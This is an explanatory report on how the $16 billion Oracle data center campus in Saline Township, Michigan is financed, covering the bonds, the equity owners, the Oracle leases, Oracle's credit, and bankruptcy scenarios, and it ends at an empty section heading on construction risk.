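# How the $16 Billion Oracle Data Center in Saline Township, Michigan Is Financed

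## The campus, the companies and the basic terms

In April 2026 the developer Related Digital and funds of the investment firm Blackstone raised about $16 billion to build a data center campus for Oracle, the software and cloud computing company. The site is in Saline Township, Michigan, a farming community southwest of Ann Arbor. Bonds that pay 7.5% interest a year and fall due in 2045 make up $14 billion of the financing. The other $2 billion or so is equity, the owners' own money, which takes the first loss and keeps whatever remains after the lenders are repaid. The companies announced the financing on April 24, the day the bonds priced, in a joint press release, *Related Digital Announces Financing for $16 Billion Oracle Data Center Project* (Bank of America, 2026). The transaction closed on April 30, according to Related Digital's law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). Oracle will rent the whole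 campus, fill it with computers and run it for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The bondholders are relying on Oracle's rent to repay them.

### The campus

Related Digital calls the campus The Barn, after a red barn at the entrance. It takes up about 250 acres of former farmland. Walbridge (2026), the Detroit construction firm serving as general contractor, describes three single-story data halls of 550,000 square feet each, or about 1.65 million square feet in all. *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* (Goldman, 2026) gives the data center's size as 21 million square feet. That figure cannot be floor space, because single-story buildings of that size would cover about 480 acres, nearly twice the construction site.

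The companies describe three buildings, while KBRA (2026), the agency that rated the bonds, lists four because it includes a core building alongside the three data halls that hold computers. Bridge Michigan reported in June that the head of Related Digital's parent company listed the same four buildings, plus two pads for electrical substations.

The capacity figures are harder to reconcile. The companies advertise "more than a gigawatt", KBRA gives 974 megawatts (slightly less than one gigawatt), and Goldman reports that the utility DTE Energy will supply roughly 1.4 gigawatts. These numbers probably measure different things. A data center draws more electricity than its computers use, because cooling and power conversion also use some. If KBRA's 974 megawatts is the power available to the computers, most of the gap up to 1.4 gigawatts would be overhead and reserve, and "more than a gigawatt"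 would be a loose description of the whole. KBRA does not define the figure in its announcement, so this is a guess. For the financing, 974 megawatts is still the better number, since KBRA published it to describe the property behind the notes to bondholders.

Sources also differ on when construction began. KBRA gives November 2025, and a resident told Goldman that Related Digital had been "moving dirt" since that month. Buck (2026), in *Saline Township Data Center Largest Construction Project in Michigan*, gives early 2026, which was also the plan when Related Digital (2025) first announced the project on October 30. A remark from Oracle explains most of the difference. Pitcock (2025), in *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan*, wrote in December that the company looked forward to "full construction" in the first quarter of 2026. The earth-moving therefore began in November,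 and a date such as February 2026 can only refer to the heavier building work that followed. Michigan's governor and OpenAI's chief executive attended a ceremonial groundbreaking on June 1, 2026, but work had been going on for months by then, as The Sun Times News' *‘The Barn’ Opens Its Doors as AI Giants Make Their Case* (2026) noted.

Related Digital was able to start in November because of a lawsuit. In September 2025 the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the farmland. Two days later the developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township had unreasonably excluded a legitimate land use. Within weeks the township agreed to a settlement that let the project go ahead. Goldman reports that in February 2026 a judge rejected a neighbor's attempt to challenge the settlement, and that the neighbor was planning to appeal. KBRA says the project has all its key permits.

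By early June every building was under construction and the first data hall was nearing completion, according to Kilman's *Oracle, OpenAI Begin Construction on Michigan Data Center Campus*. In late August Related Digital (2026) counted more than 1,800 workers on the project and one million hours of work, up from about 200,000 hours reported by Walbridge in early May. KBRA expects the buildings to reach substantial completion in stages between December 2026 and January 2028.

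The $16 billion covers construction and development, not computers, according to Bridge Michigan. Oracle will spend another $40 billion to outfit the buildings, which is why some local coverage calls the project a "$56 billion data center." Another figure, $43 billion, is the estimated value that the township board adopted in July 2026, in place of $4.8 billion, when it agreed to the full tax break Oracle had requested (Meerschaert, 2026, *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle*). Neither the $56 billion nor the $43 billion is the amount that investors put up in April.

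### Why Oracle rents

Pitcock, an Oracle senior vice president, calls the company the campus's "future tenant" but does not explain why Oracle did not build the campus for itself. The likely reason is that an owner has to raise $16 billion before the campus earns anything. As a tenant, Oracle leaves that to others and pays for the buildings gradually through rent, while it also has some $40 billion of equipment to buy.

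Oracle's rent must cover 7.5% interest for the bondholders and a profit for the owners, and Oracle will not own the buildings when the leases end. Renting also does not free Oracle from the commitment, because the parent company, Oracle Corporation, guarantees the leases.

Oracle has used the same arrangement elsewhere. According to a Financial Times report quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the investment firm Blue Owl had been the primary backer of Oracle's largest US data centers. Blue Owl would typically set up a separate company to own the data center and lease it to Oracle. The Financial Times also reported that Blue Owl's talks over Saline Township had stalled. The investors later changed, but Oracle remained the tenant.

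### The parties

The developer is Related Digital, the data center business of Related Companies, a large New York property firm. By May 2025, Related Digital had a deal to buy the site from three local landowners. Blackstone, which manages more than $1.3 trillion, invested equity through its funds, as its law firm, Simpson Thacher, confirms in *Related Digital and Blackstone Finance $16 Billion Oracle Data Center Project* (2026).

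The two firms borrowed the $14 billion through a joint venture rather than directly. The venture owns RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC, which issued the bonds. That company exists to build and own the campus and to borrow against it. The bonds are formally called senior secured notes. "Secured" means that the holders have a claim on specific property if the issuer fails to pay, and "senior" means that they rank ahead of other creditors for repayment.

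Oracle America Cloud Services LLC, an Oracle subsidiary, holds four triple-net leases that cover the whole campus. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays taxes, insurance, maintenance and operating costs in addition to rent. PIMCO's material for one of its property funds describes the tenant as paying all the expenses that would otherwise fall to the landlord.

OpenAI is Oracle's customer, and the campus is part of the two companies' plan to add 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity under the name Stargate. But KBRA names only Oracle companies as tenant and guarantor. By KBRA's description, Oracle would still owe the rent if OpenAI stopped paying it. OpenAI's fortunes matter to the bondholders mainly because they affect Oracle.

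On the lending side, Bank of America was structuring agent and financial adviser, so it helped design the deal and bring it to investors. Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo also advised Related Digital. The securities arms of these three banks and Credit Agricole were the "initial purchasers", according to Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised them. Initial purchasers buy bonds from the issuer and resell them to investors. These banks did so under Rule 144A, which lets a company sell bonds in the United States without registering them with the securities regulator if only large institutions can buy them.

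The largest of those institutions was PIMCO, an asset manager that specializes in bonds. It bought the debt for "funds and accounts" it manages, so most of the money at risk presumably belongs to its clients. The companies call PIMCO the anchor of the debt, meaning a buyer that commits early to a large share and so helps set the terms.

### Bonds, yields and spreads in a small example

A miniature version of the deal introduces the financial terms. Suppose two investors form a company that will build one warehouse and do nothing else. The warehouse costs $1,600. The investors put in $200 of equity, and the company borrows the other $1,400 by selling fourteen bonds.

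Each bond is a promise to repay $100, its face value or par, with 7.5% interest. For simplicity, suppose the bonds last one year. A buyer who pays the full $100 receives $107.50 at the end of the year, a return of 7.5%. If buyers are nervous and will pay only $98, the company still owes $107.50, so a buyer earns $9.50 on $98, or about 9.7%. This return is called the yield. The coupon, the interest rate printed on the bond, stays fixed, so the yield rises as the price falls.

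Investors judge whether 9.7% is generous by comparing it with what they could earn almost without risk. If a one-year US Treasury bond yields 4%, the warehouse bond has a spread of 5.7 percentage points, or 570 basis points. The spread compensates the buyer for the risk that something goes wrong with the warehouse.

If the tenant walks out and the warehouse sells for only $1,200, the investors lose their $200 and the bondholders divide the $1,200, which is less than they lent. The bondholders cannot go after the investors' houses or other businesses for the difference, because the borrower was the company and it owned only a warehouse. The bondholders are also protected from the investors' other debts. If an investor goes bankrupt for unrelated reasons, that investor's creditors should not be able to seize the warehouse ahead of the bondholders. RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC is a special-purpose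 company, a type of company set up to create this separation.

The example has the same proportions as the real deal, in which debt pays for about seven-eighths of the project. The real notes sold at 98.75, a small discount to par. On a one-year note, that discount would add more than a percentage point to the yield. These notes run to 2045, so the gain is spread over many years, and their yield at the sale was only a little above 7.5%.

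### What the documents confirm

The full bond documents are not public because a Rule 144A sale needs no public registration. Some of the deal's terms come from named parties or advisers, others come from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg, and one is calculated by subtraction.

| Fact | Basis |
|---|---|
| $14 billion of 7.500% senior secured notes due 2045 | Stated by Paul Hastings, the initial purchasers' law firm |
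| A Related Digital–Blackstone joint venture owns the issuer | Stated by Paul Hastings |
| Closing on April 30, 2026 | Stated by Gibson Dunn, a law firm for Related Digital |
| Four triple-net leases with an Oracle Corporation guarantee | Stated by KBRA, the rating agency |
| Total equity of about $2 billion | Calculated: $16 billion less $14 billion |
| Blackstone's equity of about $2 billion | Reported by Bloomberg, not confirmed by the companies |
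| PIMCO's purchase of about $10 billion | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Sale price of 98.75 | Bloomberg's unnamed sources and market data |

The documented facts are well supported, since law firms on different sides of the transaction give matching accounts. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Related Digital on Lease and Financing* (2026), for instance, also reports that the deal had closed. A preliminary rating from KBRA (2026), dated April 24, describes the campus and the leases the same way as the final rating of May 1.

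The reported figures need more care, partly because repetition by other outlets makes them look better supported than they are. The $10 billion figure for PIMCO comes from Bloomberg's *Oracle’s US$16bil data centre financing wraps*. Reuters' *Related Digital secures financing for $16 billion Oracle data center in Michigan* (2026) credited Bloomberg for the number, and PIMCO declined to comment. Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal* took the $2 billion figure for Blackstone from an earlier Bloomberg story.

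Still, both numbers are plausible. The subtraction leaves about $2 billion for equity, although that has to cover both Related Digital's and Blackstone's contributions, and the joint announcement doesn't give an amount for either. The companies confirm that PIMCO anchored the debt but don't say how much it bought. If Bloomberg's sources are right, PIMCO bought about 71% of the notes, and all the other buyers together bought about $4 billion.

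## How equity and debt add up to $16 billion

Related Digital and Blackstone's funds own the issuer, RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC, through a joint venture formed for this project. The issuer owns the campus, collects Oracle's rent and owes the $14 billion in debt.

Related Digital and Blackstone use the joint venture to settle matters between themselves, such as who makes which decisions, who pays if costs rise and how they split the profit. The issuer deals with the tenant and the bondholders. The joint venture's terms, including each firm's ownership share, are private.

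### What the bondholders can claim

If the issuer stops paying, the holders of the senior secured notes can force a sale of the campus and keep the proceeds up to the amount they are owed. KBRA calls the property behind the notes a "collateral pool" and warns that it could lower the rating if the pool shrinks, for example through fire damage, a government taking or "building releases". The last term suggests that the issuer can remove a building from the pool under some conditions, perhaps by repaying part of the notes, but KBRA's announcement doesn't specify them.

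The leases are probably worth more to the bondholders than the buildings are. Lenders on rented property usually take rights over the leases too, so that they can collect the rent themselves after a default. If the owners defaulted while Oracle was still paying rent, a buyer would get a campus with a large tenant under contract, but if Oracle had stopped paying, the buyer would get an empty data center designed for another company.

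The bondholders can claim a shortfall from the owners' side only under a limited guaranty that Related's parent company gave for the construction period. They have no claim on Oracle's computers, because the issuer doesn't own them.

The owners keep the cash left each year after the issuer pays its interest and principal. Once the issuer has repaid the notes, the owners also keep the campus, free of this debt.

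### Reconciling the figures

The companies' headline figure is $16 billion. Terms that circulated among investors in early April, before the sale, gave a slightly more precise total of $16.3 billion, with about 15% of it in equity, according to GMT8 Press' *Pacific Investment Management Company intends to sell a portion of the assets* (2026). GMT8 Press was summarizing another outlet's report, probably Bloomberg's. AllMind AI's *Pimco Seeks to Sell Parts of $14 Billion Oracle Data Center Debt* appears to reproduce the original report's headline and first sentence.

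Fifteen percent of $16.3 billion is about $2.4 billion, which leaves $13.9 billion for debt. The banks then sold $14 billion of notes, the amount Bank of America had been aiming for since at least January, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026).

Either rounding or the sale price could account for the difference. At the reported price of 98.75, buyers paid $13.825 billion for notes with a face value of $14 billion. If the project needed $16.3 billion in cash, the owners had to supply the other $2.475 billion, or 15.2% of the total. That share is very close to the early-April terms, but the match may be a coincidence because those terms came before the final price.

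| Basis of calculation | Total | Debt | Equity | Equity share | Left for Related if Blackstone paid $2.0 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced total, notes at face value | $16.0 billion | $14.0 billion | $2.0 billion | 12.5% | Nothing |
| April total, notes at face value | $16.3 billion | $14.0 billion | $2.3 billion | 14.1% | $0.3 billion |
| April terms as reported | $16.3 billion | $13.9 billion | $2.4 billion | 15% | $0.4 billion |
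| April total, cash paid for the notes | $16.3 billion | $13.8 billion | $2.5 billion | 15.2% | $0.5 billion |

The last column is inferred from rounded numbers, and Blackstone's "about $2 billion" could easily be off by $100 million or more. But Related Digital probably contributed some equity. Kirkland & Ellis, which advised Related Digital, and Simpson Thacher, which advised Blackstone, both describe equity from Related Digital and Blackstone. Bloomberg also reported that Blackstone contributed about $2 billion "of the equity", which allows for a second contribution. Related Digital's share seems most likely to have been $300 million to $500 million.

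Related Digital's contribution need not have been cash. Developers often get credit for land and work they have already paid for, and Related Digital had been preparing the site since November. Its share of the profit may also be larger than its share of the money invested, because developers in property ventures commonly receive an extra cut once the financial partner has earned an agreed return. It is not public whether Related Digital has such an arrangement with Blackstone.

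### What the money buys

Paul Hastings says the notes are for the "development, construction and ownership" of the project. The detailed budget is private, but KBRA and the companies have disclosed enough to separate most of the issuer's costs from Oracle's.

| Item | Who pays | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | The issuer | KBRA |
| Equipment that the landlord buys and the builder installs | The issuer | KBRA |
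| Reserve for cost overruns | The issuer | KBRA |
| Land | Probably the issuer | Inference: the issuer owns the campus |
| Interest before rent begins | Probably the issuer | Inference: the issuer has no other business |
| Computers and chips | Oracle | Bridge Michigan and Pitcock |
| Battery storage | Oracle | The companies' joint announcement |
| Transmission lines and the onsite substation | Oracle | Pitcock |

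KBRA doesn't list the equipment that the landlord buys. In data centers, it usually includes backup generators, electrical switchgear and cooling machinery, which owners order early because manufacturers have long waiting lists. The landlord therefore pays for at least some of the power and cooling equipment. Oracle pays for the computers and, according to an announcement by Bank of America and the other companies, all of the new battery storage. Pitcock says Oracle also pays for the new power lines and the substation.

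Land is a minor cost. Even at an assumed $100,000 an acre, the whole 575-acre property would cost less than $60 million, or under half of one percent of the total.

Interest is a much larger cost. The issuer sold all the notes at once, so from the closing date it owes interest on the full $14 billion, including the part it has not yet spent. At 7.5%, that is $1.05 billion a year, or $87.5 million a month. If no rent arrived until January 2028, when KBRA expects the last building to be substantially complete, the interest would come to about $1.8 billion. The actual amount depends on when rent starts under each lease and on what the issuer earns on its unspent cash, but as much as a tenth of the money raised could go to bondholders as interest before the campus is finished.

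KBRA puts the reserve for cost overruns at about 12.4% of the project budget. If that budget is the whole $16.3 billion, the reserve is about $2 billion, nearly as much as the owners' entire investment.

The $43 billion valuation that Saline Township adopted in July is a poor measure of the assets backing the notes. Oracle gave that figure when it sought relief on both real and personal property taxes, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). Personal property includes movable equipment, so much of the $43 billion is probably Oracle's computers. Comparing the $14 billion of debt with the full $43 billion would make the notes look far safer than they are.

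The tax break matters little to the owners because Oracle pays the property taxes under its leases, so it should get the saving. Bridge Michigan estimated that the break would be worth $147 million a year at the full valuation.

### Who loses first

If the campus is initially worth $16.3 billion and has $14 billion owed on it, the owners' $2.3 billion absorbs the first losses. If the value then falls by 10%, to about $14.7 billion, a sale would still repay the bondholders in full, but the owners would have only about $670 million left, a loss of 71%. A fall of about 14.1% would eliminate their entire investment.

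Beyond that point the bondholders lose money. If the issuer defaulted and the campus sold for 30% less than it cost, or $11.4 billion, the owners would get nothing. The bondholders would recover about 81 cents per dollar of face value and lose $2.6 billion in total. If funds and accounts managed by PIMCO still held $10 billion of the notes, their share of the loss would be about $1.85 billion. Unpaid interest and the costs of the sale would increase these losses. Six months of missed interest would come to $525 million.

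Blackstone might have lent to the project as well as invested equity in it. Bloomberg reported in January that Blackstone was considering doing both. Any notes it bought would rank equally with PIMCO's and ahead of its own equity. The companies have mentioned only its equity.

Even if the campus falls in value, the issuer can keep paying bondholders interest as long as Oracle pays rent. The bondholders lose principal only if the payments stop and the campus is worth too little to cover the debt. Both could easily happen together. If Oracle stopped paying because demand for AI computing had collapsed, few other companies would want a campus of this size.

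Cost is also an imperfect measure of value. Developers hope a finished, rented property will be worth more than they spent on it, which would better protect the bondholders. But the cost includes $1.8 billion of interest paid during construction, which nobody can resell. Without it, the money put into the campus would be about $14.5 billion, barely more than the debt.

The cushion should grow as the issuer repays principal. Once the issuer owes $7 billion, the campus could lose 57% of its original value and a sale would still repay the bondholders. The notes are therefore most exposed to a fall in the campus's value in their early years.

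### Why the owners borrow so much

Borrowing raises the owners' return if the campus earns a higher rate on its cost than the interest rate on the debt. If the campus earned $1.47 billion a year, or 9% of its cost, the owners would have about $417 million left after paying $1.05 billion of interest. That is an 18% return on the $2.3 billion they invested. If they had instead paid half the cost themselves and borrowed the rest at the same interest rate, they would earn 10.5%.

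The effect reverses if the campus earns less than 7.5%. At 7%, the owners with $14 billion of debt would earn only 4%, while owners who had borrowed half would earn 6.5%. So borrowing this much makes sense only if the owners are confident about the rent.

Borrowing also limits how much each firm has to commit. Blackstone's $2 billion is half of what it first considered, according to Bisnow. Related Digital says it has $45 billion of projects in development, and it can build more of them if each one needs less equity.

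The owners have not announced a target return, but KBRA's figures allow a rough estimate. KBRA expects the project's cash to average 1.14 times its debt payments. If the issuer repaid the notes in equal annual installments over 19 years, it would pay the bondholders about $1.4 billion a year, and the extra 14% would leave about $200 million a year for the owners. (The real repayment schedule is less even, and this estimate ignores taxes, fees and the construction period.)

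If the campus were worthless at the end of the 19 years, receiving $200 million a year on a $2.3 billion investment would give the owners a return of only about 5.6% a year, less than the bondholders earn for taking less risk. Blackstone and Related would hardly accept that, so they must expect a higher return. To earn 10% a year, they would need the campus to be worth about $3.8 billion once the debt is paid off. To earn 12%, they would need it to be worth about $7.1 billion, or 44% of what it cost.

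KBRA reports that repaying the notes does not depend on Oracle renewing its leases, but the owners' profit may well depend on a renewal, or on finding another tenant or a buyer for buildings that will by then be almost 20 years old. KBRA's forecast may be more cautious than the owners' own, in which case the owners need less money from the campus when the current leases end.

They could also come out ahead much sooner by replacing the notes with cheaper debt. Once the buildings are finished and Oracle is paying rent, the project will be less risky, and new lenders might accept a lower rate. Each percentage point off the rate on $14 billion would save $140 million a year, raising the owners' estimated annual cash by about 70%. This helps explain why Related and Bank of America wanted the right to repay the debt early (Bloomberg, republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2026). PIMCO agreed to an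 early-repayment option only in a form that would protect its returns. The issuer would probably have to pay the bondholders to use the option, which would reduce the saving.

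## The Oracle leases that pay the bondholders

Once the campus is running, Oracle's rent will be the issuer's only regular income. The money will reach bondholders through three separate contracts: OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle America Cloud Services LLC pays rent to the issuer, and the issuer pays interest and principal on the notes.

The rent is not public, but debt payments are about $1.4 billion a year, and at KBRA's average of 1.14 times that amount, the rent would be roughly $1.6 billion a year. OpenAI has to pay Oracle far more than that for Oracle to make a profit, because Oracle also buys the computers and the electricity. Spread evenly over six years, $40 billion of equipment would cost $6.7 billion a year, about four times the rent.

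Oracle owes the rent whether or not OpenAI pays, so Oracle would bear the loss if OpenAI missed a payment. The bondholders could lose money if Oracle missed a rent payment.

Oracle's leases probably also last longer than its contract with OpenAI for the campus. Repaying the notes doesn't depend on Oracle renewing the leases, so they must run until about 2045. Oracle's customer contracts are mostly shorter. According to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), Oracle expects to earn about 80% of its contracted revenue within five years. That figure covers all customers, and OpenAI's contract could be longer than most. But Oracle warns that its data center leases typically do not match its customer contracts in length or price. It may have to sell the Michigan campus's computing capacity two or three times before the leases end, and its rent will stay the same even if the price of that capacity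 falls.

### What the leases require of Oracle

The four leases are private, but KBRA describes their main provisions. Each sets a fixed date when rent begins, so Oracle pays rent on idle buildings if its chips arrive late or OpenAI isn't ready for the space. The fixed date also protects the bondholders if construction runs late, since Oracle can't terminate a lease for late delivery.

After that date, Oracle has only limited rights to end a lease or claim a rent reduction (an abatement), so it bears the risk that demand for computing falls. KBRA doesn't say when Oracle could use these rights. Commercial leases often allow an abatement after a fire or when the government takes the property. If these leases do too, the issuer would need insurance to replace the lost rent.

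Lenders had demanded lease changes that would make Oracle pay even if it didn't use all the capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Bisnow. Rent that varied with use would have exposed bondholders to changes in OpenAI's demand for computing, which is hard to forecast for five years, let alone twenty. The companies haven't confirmed that lenders asked for these changes or said what Oracle conceded, but the terms KBRA describes are consistent with the lenders getting most of what they wanted.

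The landlord has no duty to maintain any part of the premises once construction is finished, whereas many triple-net leases leave the landlord responsible for the roof and structure. Oracle pays if the cooling system wears out or electricity prices double.

KBRA also expects the leases to contain no service level agreements. In many data center leases, the landlord promises to keep power and cooling available nearly all the time and credits the tenant when they fail. Such credits would make the issuer's income depend on how well the buildings are run. Without them, Oracle bears the cost of an outage and may also owe compensation to its own customers.

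Oracle needs the landlord's written consent to transfer a lease to an outside company. This protects the issuer against a weaker company taking Oracle's place. Oracle doesn't need consent to transfer a lease to an affiliate. That exception would be dangerous without the parent company's guarantee, because Oracle could move the leases into a subsidiary with no money. KBRA doesn't explain what happens to the guarantee after a transfer, but the bondholders would presumably have insisted that it continue.

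Oracle has more freedom to sublet. It needs the landlord's consent only if the new occupant is an affiliate of the landlord, so it could replace OpenAI with another technology company. A tenant that sublets normally still owes the full rent, so Oracle would cover the shortfall if the new occupant paid less.

These provisions protect the bondholders only to the extent that Oracle can pay. The tenant is a subsidiary that may have few assets of its own, so the guarantee from its parent, Oracle Corporation, is important. If the subsidiary doesn't pay, the issuer can demand the money from the parent. KBRA's announcement doesn't mention a limit on the guaranteed amount, but the guarantee is not public.

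### Whether investors are lending against the building or against Oracle

The campus secures the notes, and Oracle is not the borrower. But the facility's projected cash flows are Oracle's rent, so an investor can't assess them without assessing Oracle's creditworthiness. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund* treats the two as separate, describing investors as lending against one facility's projected cash flows "rather than the creditworthiness of a $400 billion enterprise."

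KBRA could raise its rating of the notes after construction if Oracle's credit improves, and lower it if Oracle's credit deteriorates. Lenders also paid attention to the tenant. In January, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that data center projects with Oracle as a tenant were having trouble getting financing, according to Bisnow.

Shuli Ren argued in a November 2025 Bloomberg column that bond managers treated the borrower in a similar deal, for Meta's Louisiana data center, as a Meta subsidiary, even though Meta owned only a minority stake in the venture behind it. The Michigan notes moved with Oracle's debt a few days after they were sold, when news broke that OpenAI had missed internal targets, but Treasury & Risk described the change in the notes as marginal.

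### Oracle's finances and its dependence on OpenAI

Oracle is profitable, but it spends more cash than its business generates. Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was negative $23.7 billion in the year to May 2026, according to Verdict. For the following quarter, Oracle (2026) reported negative free cash flow of $5 billion. That would have been much worse without customer prepayments, which totaled $11.4 billion according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026).

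| Measure | Amount | Date or period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $67.4 billion | Year to May 31, 2026 | Oracle's annual report |
| Net income | $17.1 billion | Year to May 31, 2026 | Oracle's annual report |
| Capital spending | $55.7 billion | Year to May 31, 2026 | Oracle's annual report |
| Debt | $129.5 billion | May 31, 2026 | Oracle's annual report |
| Leases not yet begun | $288 billion | August 31, 2026 | EconoTimes |
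| Contracted future revenue | $664 billion | August 31, 2026 | Oracle's quarterly results |

The $288 billion is separate from the debt and consists of commitments under leases that had not yet taken effect. It probably includes the Saline Township leases, which would account for about a tenth of it at $1.6 billion a year for 19 years. If the leases in the total run for 17 years on average, Oracle will owe about $17 billion a year in additional rent, roughly as much as its net income last year. Oracle can afford that only if its revenue grows enormously.

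Oracle has signed contracts for $664 billion in revenue that it has yet to earn, and much of that depends on OpenAI. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) reports that the rating agency S&P estimated OpenAI's share at around half of the $638 billion Oracle had under contract in May. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of the $664 billion at about 45%. Both estimates come to roughly $300 billion.

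OpenAI has been much less important to Oracle's past revenue, as no customer accounted for 10% or more of it in any of the last three fiscal years. Oracle's existing software business could survive the loss of OpenAI, but the company has taken on leases and debt to serve a much larger business that it doesn't yet have.

Dubitsky argues that Oracle's credit ratings are about six notches too high and that its true debt burden is more than nine times its earnings, a much harsher view than S&P's. Oracle does have some protection against a sudden crisis. About 69% of its borrowings at the end of May fall due after May 2031. It also had an unused $10 billion credit line, and it raised $20 billion over the summer by selling stock. All this makes a default unlikely in the next year or two, but it gives little assurance about the 2030s, when the bondholders will still be owed much of their money.

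### If OpenAI buys less

If OpenAI stopped using the Michigan campus in 2029, Oracle would lose the income but still owe the rent, so the issuer could keep paying the bondholders. An extra $1.6 billion a year in costs would hurt Oracle but not threaten its survival, since that is only about 2.4% of last year's revenue.

Oracle would look for another customer. In the summer quarter, it renewed or resold all its expiring contracts for graphics processors, the main chips used for AI, at prices 20% higher, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report on the company's September earnings call. Most of those chips were at least four years old. Oracle also said customers were using 97.9% of its processors. These figures suggest that Oracle could quickly fill an empty data center in today's market. But they come from a period of scarcity, and finding customers for nearly a gigawatt at once would be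 a much larger task.

The result would depend on why OpenAI left. If it had lost business to another AI company, that company might need the computers. If demand for AI computing had fallen everywhere, Oracle would be competing for customers with every other data center operator. S&P pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use some of their spare capacity for their own products, according to 董's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*, a Chinese article on the rating decision. Oracle has much less work of its own to fill the space.

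OpenAI would also be unlikely to cut back in Michigan alone. The campus is one part of a 4.5-gigawatt plan, and Oracle has signed leases and bought equipment for the other sites too. Broad cutbacks by OpenAI could therefore hurt Oracle far more than losing one campus would.

Customers have taken on some of this risk. Verdict reported that by June they had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware under large AI contracts. Oracle would lose less if one of these customers left, because it would have spent less of its own money. Oracle hasn't said whether OpenAI has such an arrangement for Saline Township.

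### If Oracle's credit rating falls but it keeps paying

S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, on July 9, less than three months after the notes were sold. S&P had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest, and it now expected free cash flow of about negative $42 billion in fiscal 2027, according to Quirke.

Nothing in KBRA's description makes the rent depend on Oracle's rating. As long as Oracle pays, a bondholder who keeps the notes until 2045 will receive every promised payment, even if the agencies downgrade the company. A bondholder who sells early may lose money, because buyers will pay less for notes that depend on a weaker tenant. If KBRA also cut the notes to junk, funds that can hold only investment-grade bonds might have to sell, pushing the price down further.

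Downgrades can also make a default more likely, because Oracle needs outside money to finish its expansion and lenders charge weaker borrowers more. *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that bond investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk by mid-July. Oracle warns that a downgrade could affect its data center leases and force it to provide more collateral under some contracts. KBRA's announcement doesn't mention such a requirement in the Michigan leases. If they contain one, it would give the bondholders extra protection just as Oracle became riskier, but it would also drain cash from the company that pays the rent.

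### If Oracle goes bankrupt

A company the size of Oracle would probably file for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganizes its debts. Under Section 365, Oracle could either assume each lease, which means keeping it and paying any overdue rent, or reject it and leave. With a court extension, Oracle would have up to 210 days to decide, and longer only if the landlord agreed. It would generally have to keep paying rent in the meantime.

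Oracle would have good reason to keep a working campus. By then it would already have bought the computers, so it would compare the campus's revenue with only the rent and running costs. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 974 megawatts continuously would cost about $600 million a year. Leaving out staff and repairs, the campus would cost Oracle $2.2 billion a year in rent and electricity, or $8.9 billion with the equipment included. If OpenAI's payments had originally just covered the full $8.9 billion, revenue could fall by about three-quarters before Oracle would save money by leaving. The incentive to stay would weaken as the computers aged, because Oracle would eventually have to replace them.

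Even if Oracle wanted to stay, it could threaten to leave unless the issuer lowered the rent. The issuer's cash is 1.14 times its debt payments, so it could accept a cut of about 12% and still pay the bondholders. Oracle might also keep some buildings and give up others, since it has four separate leases, although the campus's core building may be hard to separate from the data halls. Bankruptcy would also greatly weaken the landlord's right to refuse a new tenant, because a bankrupt tenant can generally assign a lease without the landlord's consent if the new tenant can show that it will meet the lease's terms.

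If Oracle rejected the leases, the issuer would have a claim for damages, but Section 502(b)(6) of the code limits a landlord's claim for future rent. The limit is one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, and the 15% can't exceed three years. The landlord can claim unpaid past rent as well. (Some courts apply the 15% to the total remaining rent instead of the remaining time, which makes a difference if the rent rises over the years.)

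Suppose that Oracle rejected all four leases with 15 years left. It would have owed another $24 billion in rent, but the issuer could claim only 2.25 years' worth, or $3.6 billion. The claim would normally be unsecured, so the issuer and other unsecured creditors would share whatever money remained after secured creditors had taken their collateral. If unsecured creditors received 40 cents on the dollar, the issuer would collect about $1.4 billion toward the notes, on which it might still owe close to $14 billion. The bondholders would need the other $12.6 billion to come from selling the campus or leasing it again.

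How much the guarantee would add depends on which Oracle companies were bankrupt. If only the subsidiary filed, the cap would generally not protect its parent, Oracle Corporation, so the issuer could use the guarantee to pursue the parent for its full losses, meaning the unpaid rent less whatever a new tenant paid. The guarantee therefore prevents Oracle from leaving the campus cheaply by putting only the subsidiary into bankruptcy.

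If the parent also filed for bankruptcy, most courts that have considered the question would apply the cap to the guarantee too. The federal appeals court for the western states did so in a 1999 case, *In re Arden*. A few bankruptcy courts have disagreed, reasoning that a guarantor is not a tenant. Oracle could file in Delaware, where it is incorporated, or in Texas, where it has its headquarters, and *Arden* does not bind the courts in either state. If a new tenant paid half the old rent, the issuer's uncapped loss over 15 years would be about $12 billion before discounting, more than three times the capped claim.

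The issuer could at least file claims against both companies, though it couldn't collect more in total than it was owed. The claim against the subsidiary might be worth more. According to Oracle's annual report, its subsidiaries' debts effectively rank ahead of the parent's own notes, because a subsidiary's creditors have first call on that subsidiary's assets. But how much this would help the issuer depends on what Oracle America Cloud Services owns, which isn't public.

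The cap makes the Michigan notes quite different from Oracle's own bonds in a bankruptcy. Investors holding $14 billion of Oracle's bonds could claim the full $14 billion from the company but would have no building to sell. At the same recovery of 40 cents on the dollar, they would get back $5.6 billion. The Michigan bondholders would do better as long as the empty campus sold for more than about $4.2 billion, roughly a quarter of what it cost to build.

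## Construction risk before rent begins

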